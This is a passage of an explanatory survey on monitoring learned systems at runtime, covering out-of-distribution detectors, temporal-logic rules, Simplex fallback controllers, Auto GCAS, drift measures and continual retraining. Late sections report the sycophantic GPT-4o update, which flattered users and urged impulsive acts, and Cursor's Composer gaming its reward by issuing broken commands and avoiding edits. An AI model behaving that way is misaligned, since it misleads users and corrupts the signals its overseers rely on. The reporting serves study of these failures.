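Guérin and colleagues object that researchers usually test whether a monitor can recognise unusual inputs, when its purpose is to stop wrong outputs. It is also unclear which inputs count as unusual. When they doubled the brightness of a set of small photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all these images as out-of-distribution would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

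To separate the two targets, the researchers simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs by giving it the true labels, and tested it with two types of network and 27 combinations of ordinary and unusual images. Even for images of objects outside the network's categories, where every answer is wrong, the detector usually missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. The detector missed more errors when the unusual images were damaged photographs or deliberate attacks. The ranking of six real monitors also depended on which target was used.

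The 7% understates the problem, because unusual images made up a large share of the inputs in these tests. Suppose a network is right on 94% of ordinary images and only 1 image in 1,000 shows an unknown object. It then makes about 60 errors on ordinary images for each error on an unknown object, and a perfect detector of unusual inputs would catch fewer than 2% of the network's errors.

One reply, which largely accepts the objection, is to change the definition of what a monitor should detect. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) propose that it should look for inputs the deployed model can't handle, whether the cause is an unknown object or a change in appearance. This definition also changes how some results look. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when a monitor flags an ordinary photograph because it contains several objects and the network can't single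 out one to name, but that alarm may be useful to someone who wants to catch errors.

In a second reply, Ferreira and colleagues, who include Guérin, treat unusual inputs as a separate concern. They agree that engineers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. But a monitor may catch errors caused by noise and miss those caused by unknown objects, so they want engineers to test it on every kind of unusual input that a safety analysis identifies. The runway results support this, since the activation monitor did best on ordinary images and badly on noisy ones.

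The report by Cima and colleagues gives a better reason to detect unusual inputs, even those the network may get right. An error rate measured in testing applies only to inputs like the test data, as in the example of the arc detector moved to another switchboard. The network may be right about an unfamiliar image, but the safety argument doesn't cover that image. Cima and colleagues therefore treat the out-of-distribution check as an essential part of the system and ask engineers to estimate how often it will miss unusual data.

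Input checks also leave more useful records. An alarm from the domain monitor can include the quantity and its limit, such as an angle of 5 degrees where 4 is allowed, and an alarm from the image monitor can show that the picture was too bright. An alarm from the activation monitor only identifies a unit whose value left its box. Because of superposition, an investigator may not be able to tell from that unit which part of the scene caused the alarm.

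## How can a monitor check behaviour against a rule and hand over control?

Because unfamiliar inputs and unsafe behaviour don't always coincide, engineers can also monitor the behaviour itself. In runtime verification, they write a rule about what the system must do over time, and a program checks the execution trace (the time-ordered record of the system's states, inputs and outputs) against it. If the rule comes from a written requirement, every alarm links that requirement to a specific moment in operation, even if nobody can trace the requirement to anything inside the network.

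### Rules about behaviour over time

Signal temporal logic is a common language for such rules. It combines conditions on measured quantities, such as a distance of at least 5 metres, with operators for time. "Always" means that a condition must hold at every moment of a stated period, and "eventually" means that it must hold at least once. "Until" means that one condition must hold until another becomes true, such as a car driving slowly until it is far enough from an obstacle.

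A program can also calculate a robustness score, which measures by how much the system keeps or breaks the rule. For "always keep at least 5 metres away", the score is the smallest margin so far:

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 5)

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Margin (m) | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
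| 5 | 4.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

At 4 seconds the car has moved away, but the score stays at 0.8 because it reflects the closest approach so far. At 5 seconds the car breaks the rule, and nothing it does later can make the score positive again.

Some rules set a deadline. Suppose a car must slow to below 1 metre per second within 4 seconds of a signal to stop. The margin is 1 − v, where v is the speed, and the score for "eventually" is the largest margin in the period rather than the smallest. If the speeds at one-second intervals are 12, 8, 4.5, 2 and 0.5, the last margin is 0.5, so the car has kept the rule. One second earlier the largest margin was −1, but the car hadn't broken the rule because it had time left. A monitor for such rules therefore needs a third verdict, "undecided".

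A negative score on the distance rule may come too late to help. To prevent a violation, the monitor has to act before the violation becomes unavoidable.

### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex, unverified controller normally runs the system while a simple, verified one stands by. A decision module switches to the simple controller when the complex one is about to make the system unsafe. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

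Sha (2008) later illustrated the idea with sorting. A fast program of unknown quality sorts a list, and a simple check tests the result. If the result is wrong, the system uses bubble sort, a slow method that engineers can prove correct. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, or even if a person sorts the list instead. Bubble sort also sets a lower limit on performance, which engineers can raise by verifying a faster method.

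This independence from the main controller makes the approach attractive for learned components. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use "runtime assurance" as the general term for Simplex and related designs. They point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof when they change the main controller. A team could retrain a network every week and keep the proof, as long as the vehicle, monitor and fallback stay the same.

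### Deciding when to switch

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared, after a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. The distance it needs to stop is

vt + v² / 2a = 15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

The fallback has to take over 31.25 metres from the obstacle to stop the car 5 metres short of it. A monitor that checks the distance ten times a second must add 1.5 metres, because the car travels that far between checks. At 30 metres per second, the stopping distance alone is 90 metres.

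A car travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres from the obstacle, still satisfies the 5-metre rule but can no longer brake in time to avoid violating it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that satisfy a rule now from the smaller set of states in which a controller can keep satisfying it. The monitor has to keep the system inside the smaller set.

For a car and a wall, engineers can describe that set with the formula above. For more complicated systems, the monitor can simulate the fallback manoeuvre at every step and check whether the simulated path stays safe. The path must end in a state that the system can maintain indefinitely, such as standing still for a car or circling for a fixed-wing aircraft. Errors in the model affect the result more as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

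Both methods are reliable only if their assumptions hold. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the vehicle at only 3 metres per second squared, the vehicle will hit the obstacle at about 9 metres per second even if the fallback takes over at 31.25 metres.

Some designs replace the switch with a filter that changes each command only as much as needed to keep the system safe. This avoids sudden full braking, but it requires more computation and a more detailed mathematical description of the safe set.

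### Auto GCAS

F-16 fighters have used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since 2014. The pilot is the unverified controller here. Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled until its wings were level and pulled up at 5 g. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the system carries out the manoeuvre and gives control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

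Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of such crashes. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, so the 98% estimate deserves more caution than the individual rescues.

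The designers ranked "prevent collisions" third among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and begin a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Under the resulting limit, the system counts as free of nuisance if it acts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which its recovery manoeuvre would still work. It also records data about every activation, so investigators can check whether it acted when it should have.

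This record is good evidence that a simple fallback can protect a system whose main controller nobody can verify. But the problem suits this approach unusually well, because the ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and one manoeuvre works in nearly every situation.

### Tests with learned controllers

Engineers have flown and driven similar systems with neural networks, though with less published evidence. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration in which a network plans how an aircraft should avoid an intruder while a conventional planner prepares a backup. A separate program predicts the paths of both aircraft under each plan and selects a plan. The tests included moving storms and an intentionally defective network, but Cofer reports no success rates. Cofer also reports that a solver similar to Reluplex found that a Boeing collision-avoidance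 network didn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which is the kind of fault a backup should catch.

An earlier project by the same company used a Boeing system that steers aircraft on the ground. Assured Autonomy, a page about the project, reports that the monitors intervened and maintained safety after engineers simulated a defect in the learned component. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a design meant to maintain safety even if the learned component behaves unexpectedly. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of drones with a similar system that runs independently of the autopilot. Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models.

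### Allowing for errors in prediction

When other vehicles move, the monitor has to predict the robustness score over the next few seconds, and the prediction may be wrong. Conformal prediction uses past errors to calculate how much to allow for this:

1. Collect n earlier cases in which both the predicted and the true score are known.
2. Subtract the true score from the predicted one in each case. A positive error means the prediction was too optimistic.
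3. Sort the errors and find the one at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the acceptable failure rate. This error is C.
4. Subtract C from each new prediction, and raise an alarm if the result is negative.

With 19 earlier cases and δ = 10%, C is the 18th smallest error. Suppose it is 0.8 metres. Subtracting C from a predicted margin of 1.2 metres leaves 0.4, so there is no alarm, but a predicted margin of 0.6 leaves −0.2 and triggers one. The probability is at least 90% that the true margin is no smaller than the predicted margin minus 0.8 metres.

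The guarantee holds because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, and in 18 of them it is no larger than C. This requires the 20 cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Cases are not exchangeable if they are consecutive moments of one journey, because each moment depends on the last, or if the weather changed between them.

### Monitoring safety instead of unfamiliarity

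In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) begin with a simulated cart that balances a pole. When they changed the gravity or the pole, the cart often moved very differently than in training, yet the small neural network controlling it kept the pole upright under many of the new settings. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would have stopped the system unnecessarily in those cases. They therefore predict the robustness score directly, using a form of conformal prediction that doesn't require exchangeable data.

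Their method adjusts the failure rate δₜ after every step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + 0.005 × (0.1 − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the last allowance for error was too small (a failure) and 0 if it was large enough (a success). A failure lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which makes later allowances larger, and a success raises it by 0.0005. δₜ stays steady when there is one failure for every nine successes, which is the intended failure rate of 10%.

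This guarantee requires no assumptions about the data, but it applies only to the average over time. Over T steps, the allowance is large enough in at least a fraction 0.9 − 21/T of them. In one of the experiments, the longest runs had 200 steps, so the guaranteed fraction for those runs was 79.5%. The steps where the allowance is too small could also all occur together at the most dangerous moment.

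In that experiment, a simulated car drove through corridors 1.5 metres wide and had to stay 0.3 metres from the walls. Its controller steered using 21 laser beams, and Lin and colleagues removed five of them. In a second experiment, a race car that had been trained with one other vehicle encountered up to five. The monitor predicted five steps ahead. When its predictions were poor, the researchers retrained the predictor on the cases it had got wrong and kept the old version for familiar conditions.

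| Monitor | Corridor: violations predicted | Corridor: alarms correct | Race: violations predicted | Race: alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 48% | 100% | 82% | 71% |
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 56% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Adaptive version | 56% | 92% | 97% | 54% |
| Adaptive version with retraining | 94% | 76% | 98% | 59% |

In the corridor, the adaptive version caught no more violations than the ordinary one. Nearly all the improvement came from retraining, which also lengthened the average warning from 3.1 to 4.75 steps. But retraining requires data from the new conditions, so these results don't apply when the system first encounters them. On the race track, the adaptive version helped even without retraining, but it also raised many more false alarms.

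### Betting against a safety certificate

Some controllers come with a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a danger value to each state. B is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. Under these conditions, the chance that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most B's starting value, so a system that starts at B = 0.01 has a risk of at most 1%. When a network has learned B from data, the condition on the expected value may fail in some states, or stop holding because the environment has changed.

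The evidence-accumulating monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (October 2026) tests this condition during operation by betting against it. It begins with a stake of M = 1 and updates the stake at every step:

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ × (1 + λₜ × (Bₜ₊₁ − Bₜ))

The monitor chooses the size of the bet, λₜ, before it sees the next state. The bet can't exceed 1/Bₜ, which keeps the stake from becoming negative. The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. Suppose B starts at 0.01 and doubles at every step. With the largest permitted bets, the stake doubles too, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so the alarm comes at the fifth step.

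If the certificate is valid, the bets don't make money on average, so the expected stake never exceeds 1. Suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as the stake reaches 20. If that happened in more than 5% of runs, the average stake would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The 5% limit therefore covers the whole run, however often the monitor checks and whenever it stops. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate loses this guarantee if the monitor repeats it after every step.

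The experiments used 1,000 starting states with 1,000 runs each. With a valid certificate, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. After the researchers disturbed one system enough to invalidate its certificate, alarm rates exceeded 5% for 82% of the starting states. In another system, whose learned certificate was wrong from the start, 43% of runs became unsafe. Stopping runs at the alarm, using a threshold that required extra evidence early in the run, reduced this to 23%.

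The researchers also tested a robot arm controlled by a pretrained model that turns images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands and a constant push on the hand. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left its workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, the robot stopped and locked its joints.

| 180 runs with faults | Left the workspace | Completed the task |
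|---|---|---|
| No stop | 83 | 12 |
| Stop at the alarm | 19 | 10 |
| After correcting the model's commands with the collected data | 1 | 101 |

No run without a fault triggered an alarm. But to catch more exits, the researchers had set α to 10% and lowered the threshold early in the run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms to about 27%. With the constant threshold and its limit of 10%, 40 runs left the workspace. The monitor missed exits that happened within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. It also tests only the certificate, so an arm can move towards danger without triggering an alarm if its movements are consistent with B.

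### When the monitor can't observe the state

All these calculations need a known state, such as a distance or position. But a landing aircraft has only noisy camera observations of the vehicles near the runway. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden Markov model, which contains the probability of moving from each state to the next and the probability of each observation in each state. The monitor uses a series of observations to calculate the probability of a collision within a set number of steps.

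Engineers have to estimate those probabilities from simulated runs, and rare transitions may appear only a few times. Skurka and colleagues therefore learn an interval for each probability. If the interval for a vehicle entering the runway is 5% to 20%, the monitor uses the value in that range that makes the overall risk highest. More data narrows the intervals, so the method collects extra simulations where they are still wide.

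They compared the results with an ideal monitor that knows the true probabilities. In a typical test with two robots, a model with single estimates underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the model with intervals almost always overestimated it. In a similar test, the model with intervals took 20 milliseconds to calculate each risk, compared with 1.8 for the model with single estimates. It could still underestimate the risk if the engineers left out relevant variables. For a landing scenario with about 10,000 states, every method gave results far from the ideal monitor's. Learning for a scenario with twice as many states didn't finish in 12 hours.

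Some robots have no list of states. Their software turns each camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write rules directly about these embeddings. An engineer defines a condition, such as the gripper being empty, by supplying reference images of it. The condition holds if the current embedding is within a threshold distance of the embedding of at least one reference image.

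In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, the rule is that the gripper must never hold the object, and the threshold is 0.409. Over four images, the distances to the nearest reference are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margin, which is the threshold minus the distance, falls from 0.082 to about −0.02, and the rule fails at the fourth image, where the gripper has grasped the object. They set the thresholds with conformal prediction and report that the monitors agreed well with the true states in several simulated tasks.

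Engineers can trace an alarm from such a monitor to a rule, a distance and a set of reference images. They can't tell from the alarm which part of the scene changed the distance, or whether the lighting did. Retraining the network that produces the embeddings would also change the distances, so engineers would have to set the thresholds again.

### Where rules and fallbacks fail

A monitor enforces only the rules that somebody wrote. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) uses a formal hazard analysis to find the rules for a neural autopilot that flies in formation, including limits on where it may fly. Such an analysis makes omissions less likely but can't exclude them. Exceptions to a rule also leave gaps. For example, Auto GCAS must not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, because a sudden pull-up could itself cause an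 accident.

A correct rule also fails if the monitor receives wrong data. Suppose the monitor and the main controller use the same sensor, which overestimates distances by 25%. The monitor hands over when the sensor reads 31.25 metres, but the true distance is 25 metres and the car needs 26.25 metres to stop. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that their monitor receives the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, even when the controller has lost five of its laser beams. A separate sensor for the monitor helps if it fails under different conditions from the controller's sensor. Auto GCAS also checks its own inputs and doesn't act if a subsystem it depends on has failed, which prevents a wrong manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection.

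Handing over too often is a problem even when each handover is safe. For example, a fallback controller may brake behind a slower car until the gap is large enough, then return control to a network that immediately accelerates again. Engineers can stop this cycle by requiring a larger gap before the network gets control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback keeps control for good in traditional Simplex designs. They propose returning control when it is safe and retraining the network after each unsafe command. False alarms can also lead human operators to switch the protection off. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably switch off Auto GCAS after a single unnecessary pull-up.

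Handing over control is hardest when no simple action is safe. A robot arm can stop safely, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. Driving to the hard shoulder is safer, but the fallback must then perceive and predict traffic, so it is no longer simple and may need its own neural network.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that engineers don't have to verify a fallback controller in advance. At each step, the fallback controller proposes a complete plan for keeping the system safe, and a program checks the plan before the main controller may act. If the plan fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. In one case study, this method provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe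 commands. The system still has to start with a plan that passes, and the check must correctly predict what everything nearby will do.

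## How is gradual change noticed, and what if the system keeps learning?

The monitors described so far react to strange inputs or to danger that lasts a few seconds. Some changes take months, though, and no single input looks unusual. A hospital may start to admit older patients, for example, or criminals may change how they commit fraud. Engineers call this drift. They usually respond by retraining the model, and some companies now retrain theirs several times a day on data from live users. The model then changes too, and each new version can introduce faults.

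### Changed inputs and changed answers

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish two main kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs. Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the correct answers. In symbols, with x for the input and y for the correct answer,

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Data drift changes the first factor, and concept drift changes the second. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of borrowers with permanent jobs will default, and 10% of those with temporary jobs. Both predictions are accurate at first.

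| | Applicants with permanent jobs | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 6% | 6% |
| After data drift | 30% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| After concept drift | 50% | 6% | 9% |

With data drift, more people with temporary jobs apply. A monitor that watches the inputs raises an alarm, although the model is still right about both groups. With concept drift, a recession raises the default rate among people with permanent jobs to 8%. The applicants look the same as before and the model makes the same predictions, so a monitor that sees only inputs and outputs has nothing to detect. The bank finds out when it learns the correct answers, or labels, which can take a year or more for a loan.

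### Measuring a shift

A common measure of data drift is the population stability index (PSI). Engineers divide an input into bins and compare the share of cases in each bin at two times:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the earlier share in bin i, usually from the training data, and qᵢ is the current share. Suppose a company's customers have become older.

| Age | Earlier share | Current share | Contribution |
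|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × ln 0.6 = 0.102 |
| 40 to 59 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 60 and over | 20% | 40% | 0.20 × ln 2 = 0.139 |
| Total | | | 0.241 |

No contribution can be negative, so a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another. But the total of 0.24 doesn't show the direction of the change, because the reverse shift, from older customers to younger ones, gives the same number. It also doesn't show changes within a bin or whether the model now makes more mistakes.

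The number of cases also affects PSI. With ten bins and 100 recent customers, chance produces an average PSI of about 0.09 even if nothing has changed. With 10,000 customers, the average is about 0.001.

To detect concept drift, engineers can count errors in a sliding window, which holds the most recent labelled cases. If a model normally gets 5% of cases wrong, a window of 400 cases should contain about 20 errors, with a standard deviation of

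√(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 4.4

An engineer might set the alarm to go off above 33 errors, three standard deviations above the normal count. If the error rate then doubles to 10%, each new case adds 0.05 errors to the expected count, which reaches 34 after about 280 cases. A shorter window reveals a large change sooner but makes a small one harder to distinguish from chance. If labels take a month to arrive, the alarm comes at least a month late.

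Naveed and colleagues report that when labels are missing, some engineers track the model's confidence or compare its answers with those of a second model. Neither method would help the bank, because the model's confidence wouldn't change and a second model trained on the same old loans would make the same mistake.

### Where research and practice differ

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 136 documents on monitoring, selected from more than 9,000 search results. Of these, 100 were peer-reviewed papers and 36 were "grey" literature, such as company blogs, tool documentation and unpublished papers. The search ended in early 2025 and left out large language models.

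| | Peer-reviewed | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: declining model performance | 13% | 28% |
| Motivation: safety violations | 17% | 8% |
| Motivation: scarce labels | 3% | 8% |
| Monitoring methods that need no labels | 52% | 36% |

Researchers write more about safety than practitioners do, partly because about a quarter of the research papers concern physical systems such as vehicles and robots. Practitioners complain more about scarce labels, yet fewer of their methods work without labels, possibly because companies want to measure accuracy directly, which requires at least some labels.

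The largest gap is in logging. Half of the documents describe a monitor that can log what it observes, but the share is 33 percentage points higher in the grey literature. Without a log, engineers can learn from an alarm that something has changed, but they have no data for finding the cause. The review lists only one document that tracks how often a company retrains its models or returns to an earlier version.

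### Sepsis alerts in the pandemic

The first months of COVID-19 were an unplanned test of how a deployed model responds to drift. The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff if the score is high. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts the model would have produced at a fixed threshold, with at most one per patient per day.

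| Weeks from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while alerts rose by 43%. A monitor that counted alerts would have detected no change in the first week, because patient numbers were falling as the share of patients with alerts began to rise.

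The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, after nurses reported that there were too many. By then the change was obvious to the staff, but the PSI for the shift over those six weeks was only about 0.10, if the two bins are patients with and without an alert. That is less than half the value in the age example, so a threshold suited to customers' ages could have missed the change.

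Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the larger share of alerts. That would be data drift, and the model may have been right about these patients. COVID-19 may also have changed how symptoms relate to sepsis, which would be concept drift. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't use their figures to separate the two. They add that even correct alerts may have had limited use, because many hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

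### Systems that change their own data

When a model is retrained on recent data to correct for drift, its own use has already influenced that data. Suppose a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, and the patient recovers without developing sepsis. The record then looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on many such records would learn that these patients are at low risk, just as the pneumonia model learned that asthma was protective.

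This is a feedback loop, in which a system alters the data it later learns from. The bank has one too. If its model rejects everyone with a temporary job, the bank never learns which of them would have repaid, so retraining can't correct an overly strict model. The bank could approve a small random sample of these applicants to get the missing labels, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

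*Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* (Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that sorted purchase orders for Fujitsu. A monitor looked for wrong categories, expert rules corrected them, and engineers retrained the classifier when errors became too frequent. If they trained it on the corrected orders, any mistake in the rules would pass into the next model. To trace such a mistake, engineers need to know whether each label came from a person, a rule or the model.

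### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings create a similar loop, because people rate the current model's answers and the company uses those ratings to train the next model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

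In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

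An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 in users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 in users' ratings.

| Weight of users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each add 10 percentage points to the weight of the ratings, training still favours the frank answer after either change alone, but favours the flattering answer after both.

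OpenAI's checks before release mostly gave good results. The new model did well on standard sets of test questions. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

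The A/B test and the new reward signal both relied on what users liked at the time, so the test was unlikely to expose a fault that came from pleasing them. The company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also says the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

After the release, OpenAI watched usage data and user feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

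OpenAI could reverse the fault without understanding it, because it still had the old model. It is more tentative about the cause, saying that each change "may have played a part". A direct test would be to retrain the model with different combinations of the changes, but the three named changes alone give eight combinations, and the update contained others.

The company has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good.

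### A model that learns from its users every two hours

By then, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its Tab model many times a day. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trained Tab on programmers' reactions to its suggestions.

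Their simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns more by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. To raise the average reward J, training follows its gradient:

∇J = average of R × ∇ ln π(a | s)

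Here s is the state of the code, a is the model's action, π(a | s) is the probability the model gave that action, and R is the reward. The update makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The formula holds only if the data comes from the version in training, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

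The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

Users' reactions are an imperfect label for whether a suggestion was good. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of this system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer took longer than that to read a long suggestion carefully before accepting it, the model would be trained to stop making it.

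Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version as often as every five hours, after automatic tests. In an A/B test, the method raised the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.3% and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.1%.

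Training also found two loopholes in the reward:

- The training program originally discarded examples that contained an invalid command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty.
- Composer was penalised for bad edits but not for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes. The share of replies with edits fell until the engineers noticed the trend and changed the reward.

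The engineers argue that a model's cheating is more likely to be caught by real users than in a simulation, because people who want to finish their work notice when the model doesn't help. This is plausible for code, which either works or doesn't. It was less true of GPT-4o, whose users gave good ratings to the behaviour that OpenAI later had to remove.

### Safeguards for a changing model

Frequent updates make version records more important, since an investigator has to know which of thousands of versions produced an output. *Practical security of evidence for regulated artificial intelligence modules*, by Esche, Ho and colleagues, examines this problem for measuring instruments such as taximeters. Under European guidance, each change to an instrument's software produces a new hash and requires a new assessment. The International Organization of Legal Metrology suggested in 2023 that the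 instrument instead compute a hash of its weights after each round of learning, and that the weights be stored elsewhere. With updates every two hours, a network with 10 million four-byte weights would need about 175 gigabytes of storage a year.

Esche and colleagues distinguish between learning from data that the manufacturer supplies and learning inside each instrument. In the second case, every instrument develops its own behaviour, so testing one provides little information about the others.

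They propose a monitor that needs no access to the weights. A second model first learns to predict the instrument's outputs. It then keeps comparing its predictions with the real outputs in a sliding window, and raises an alarm if its accuracy drops too far (more than 3% in their experiments). As long as there is no alarm, the second model keeps learning from the new outputs. This saves storage, but if the instrument changes slowly enough, the monitor can change with it and never raise an alarm. Comparing the instrument with its original version from time to time would expose such a change.

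A new version can also run beside the old one before replacing it. In a shadow test, both versions receive the same inputs, but only the old one acts. This is safe, but it can't show how users or other drivers would react to the new version's behaviour. An A/B test can, though it exposes some people to a possible fault.

Rollback, a return to an earlier version, limits the damage if these tests miss something, but it doesn't remove the data that the faulty version generated. If OpenAI had kept users' ratings from those few days in its training data, those ratings could have pushed the next model towards flattery again. Each rating therefore needs a link to the version that produced the answer. Rollback is also little help against concept drift, because the old version was trained on data from before the change.

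### What regulators allow

A further safeguard is to decide in advance what may change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application for a significant change to a medical device. Its optional alternative is a predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews together with the device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan has three parts:

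1. A description of each planned change, including whether software will make it automatically and whether it will apply to all devices or only some.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with performance targets set in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

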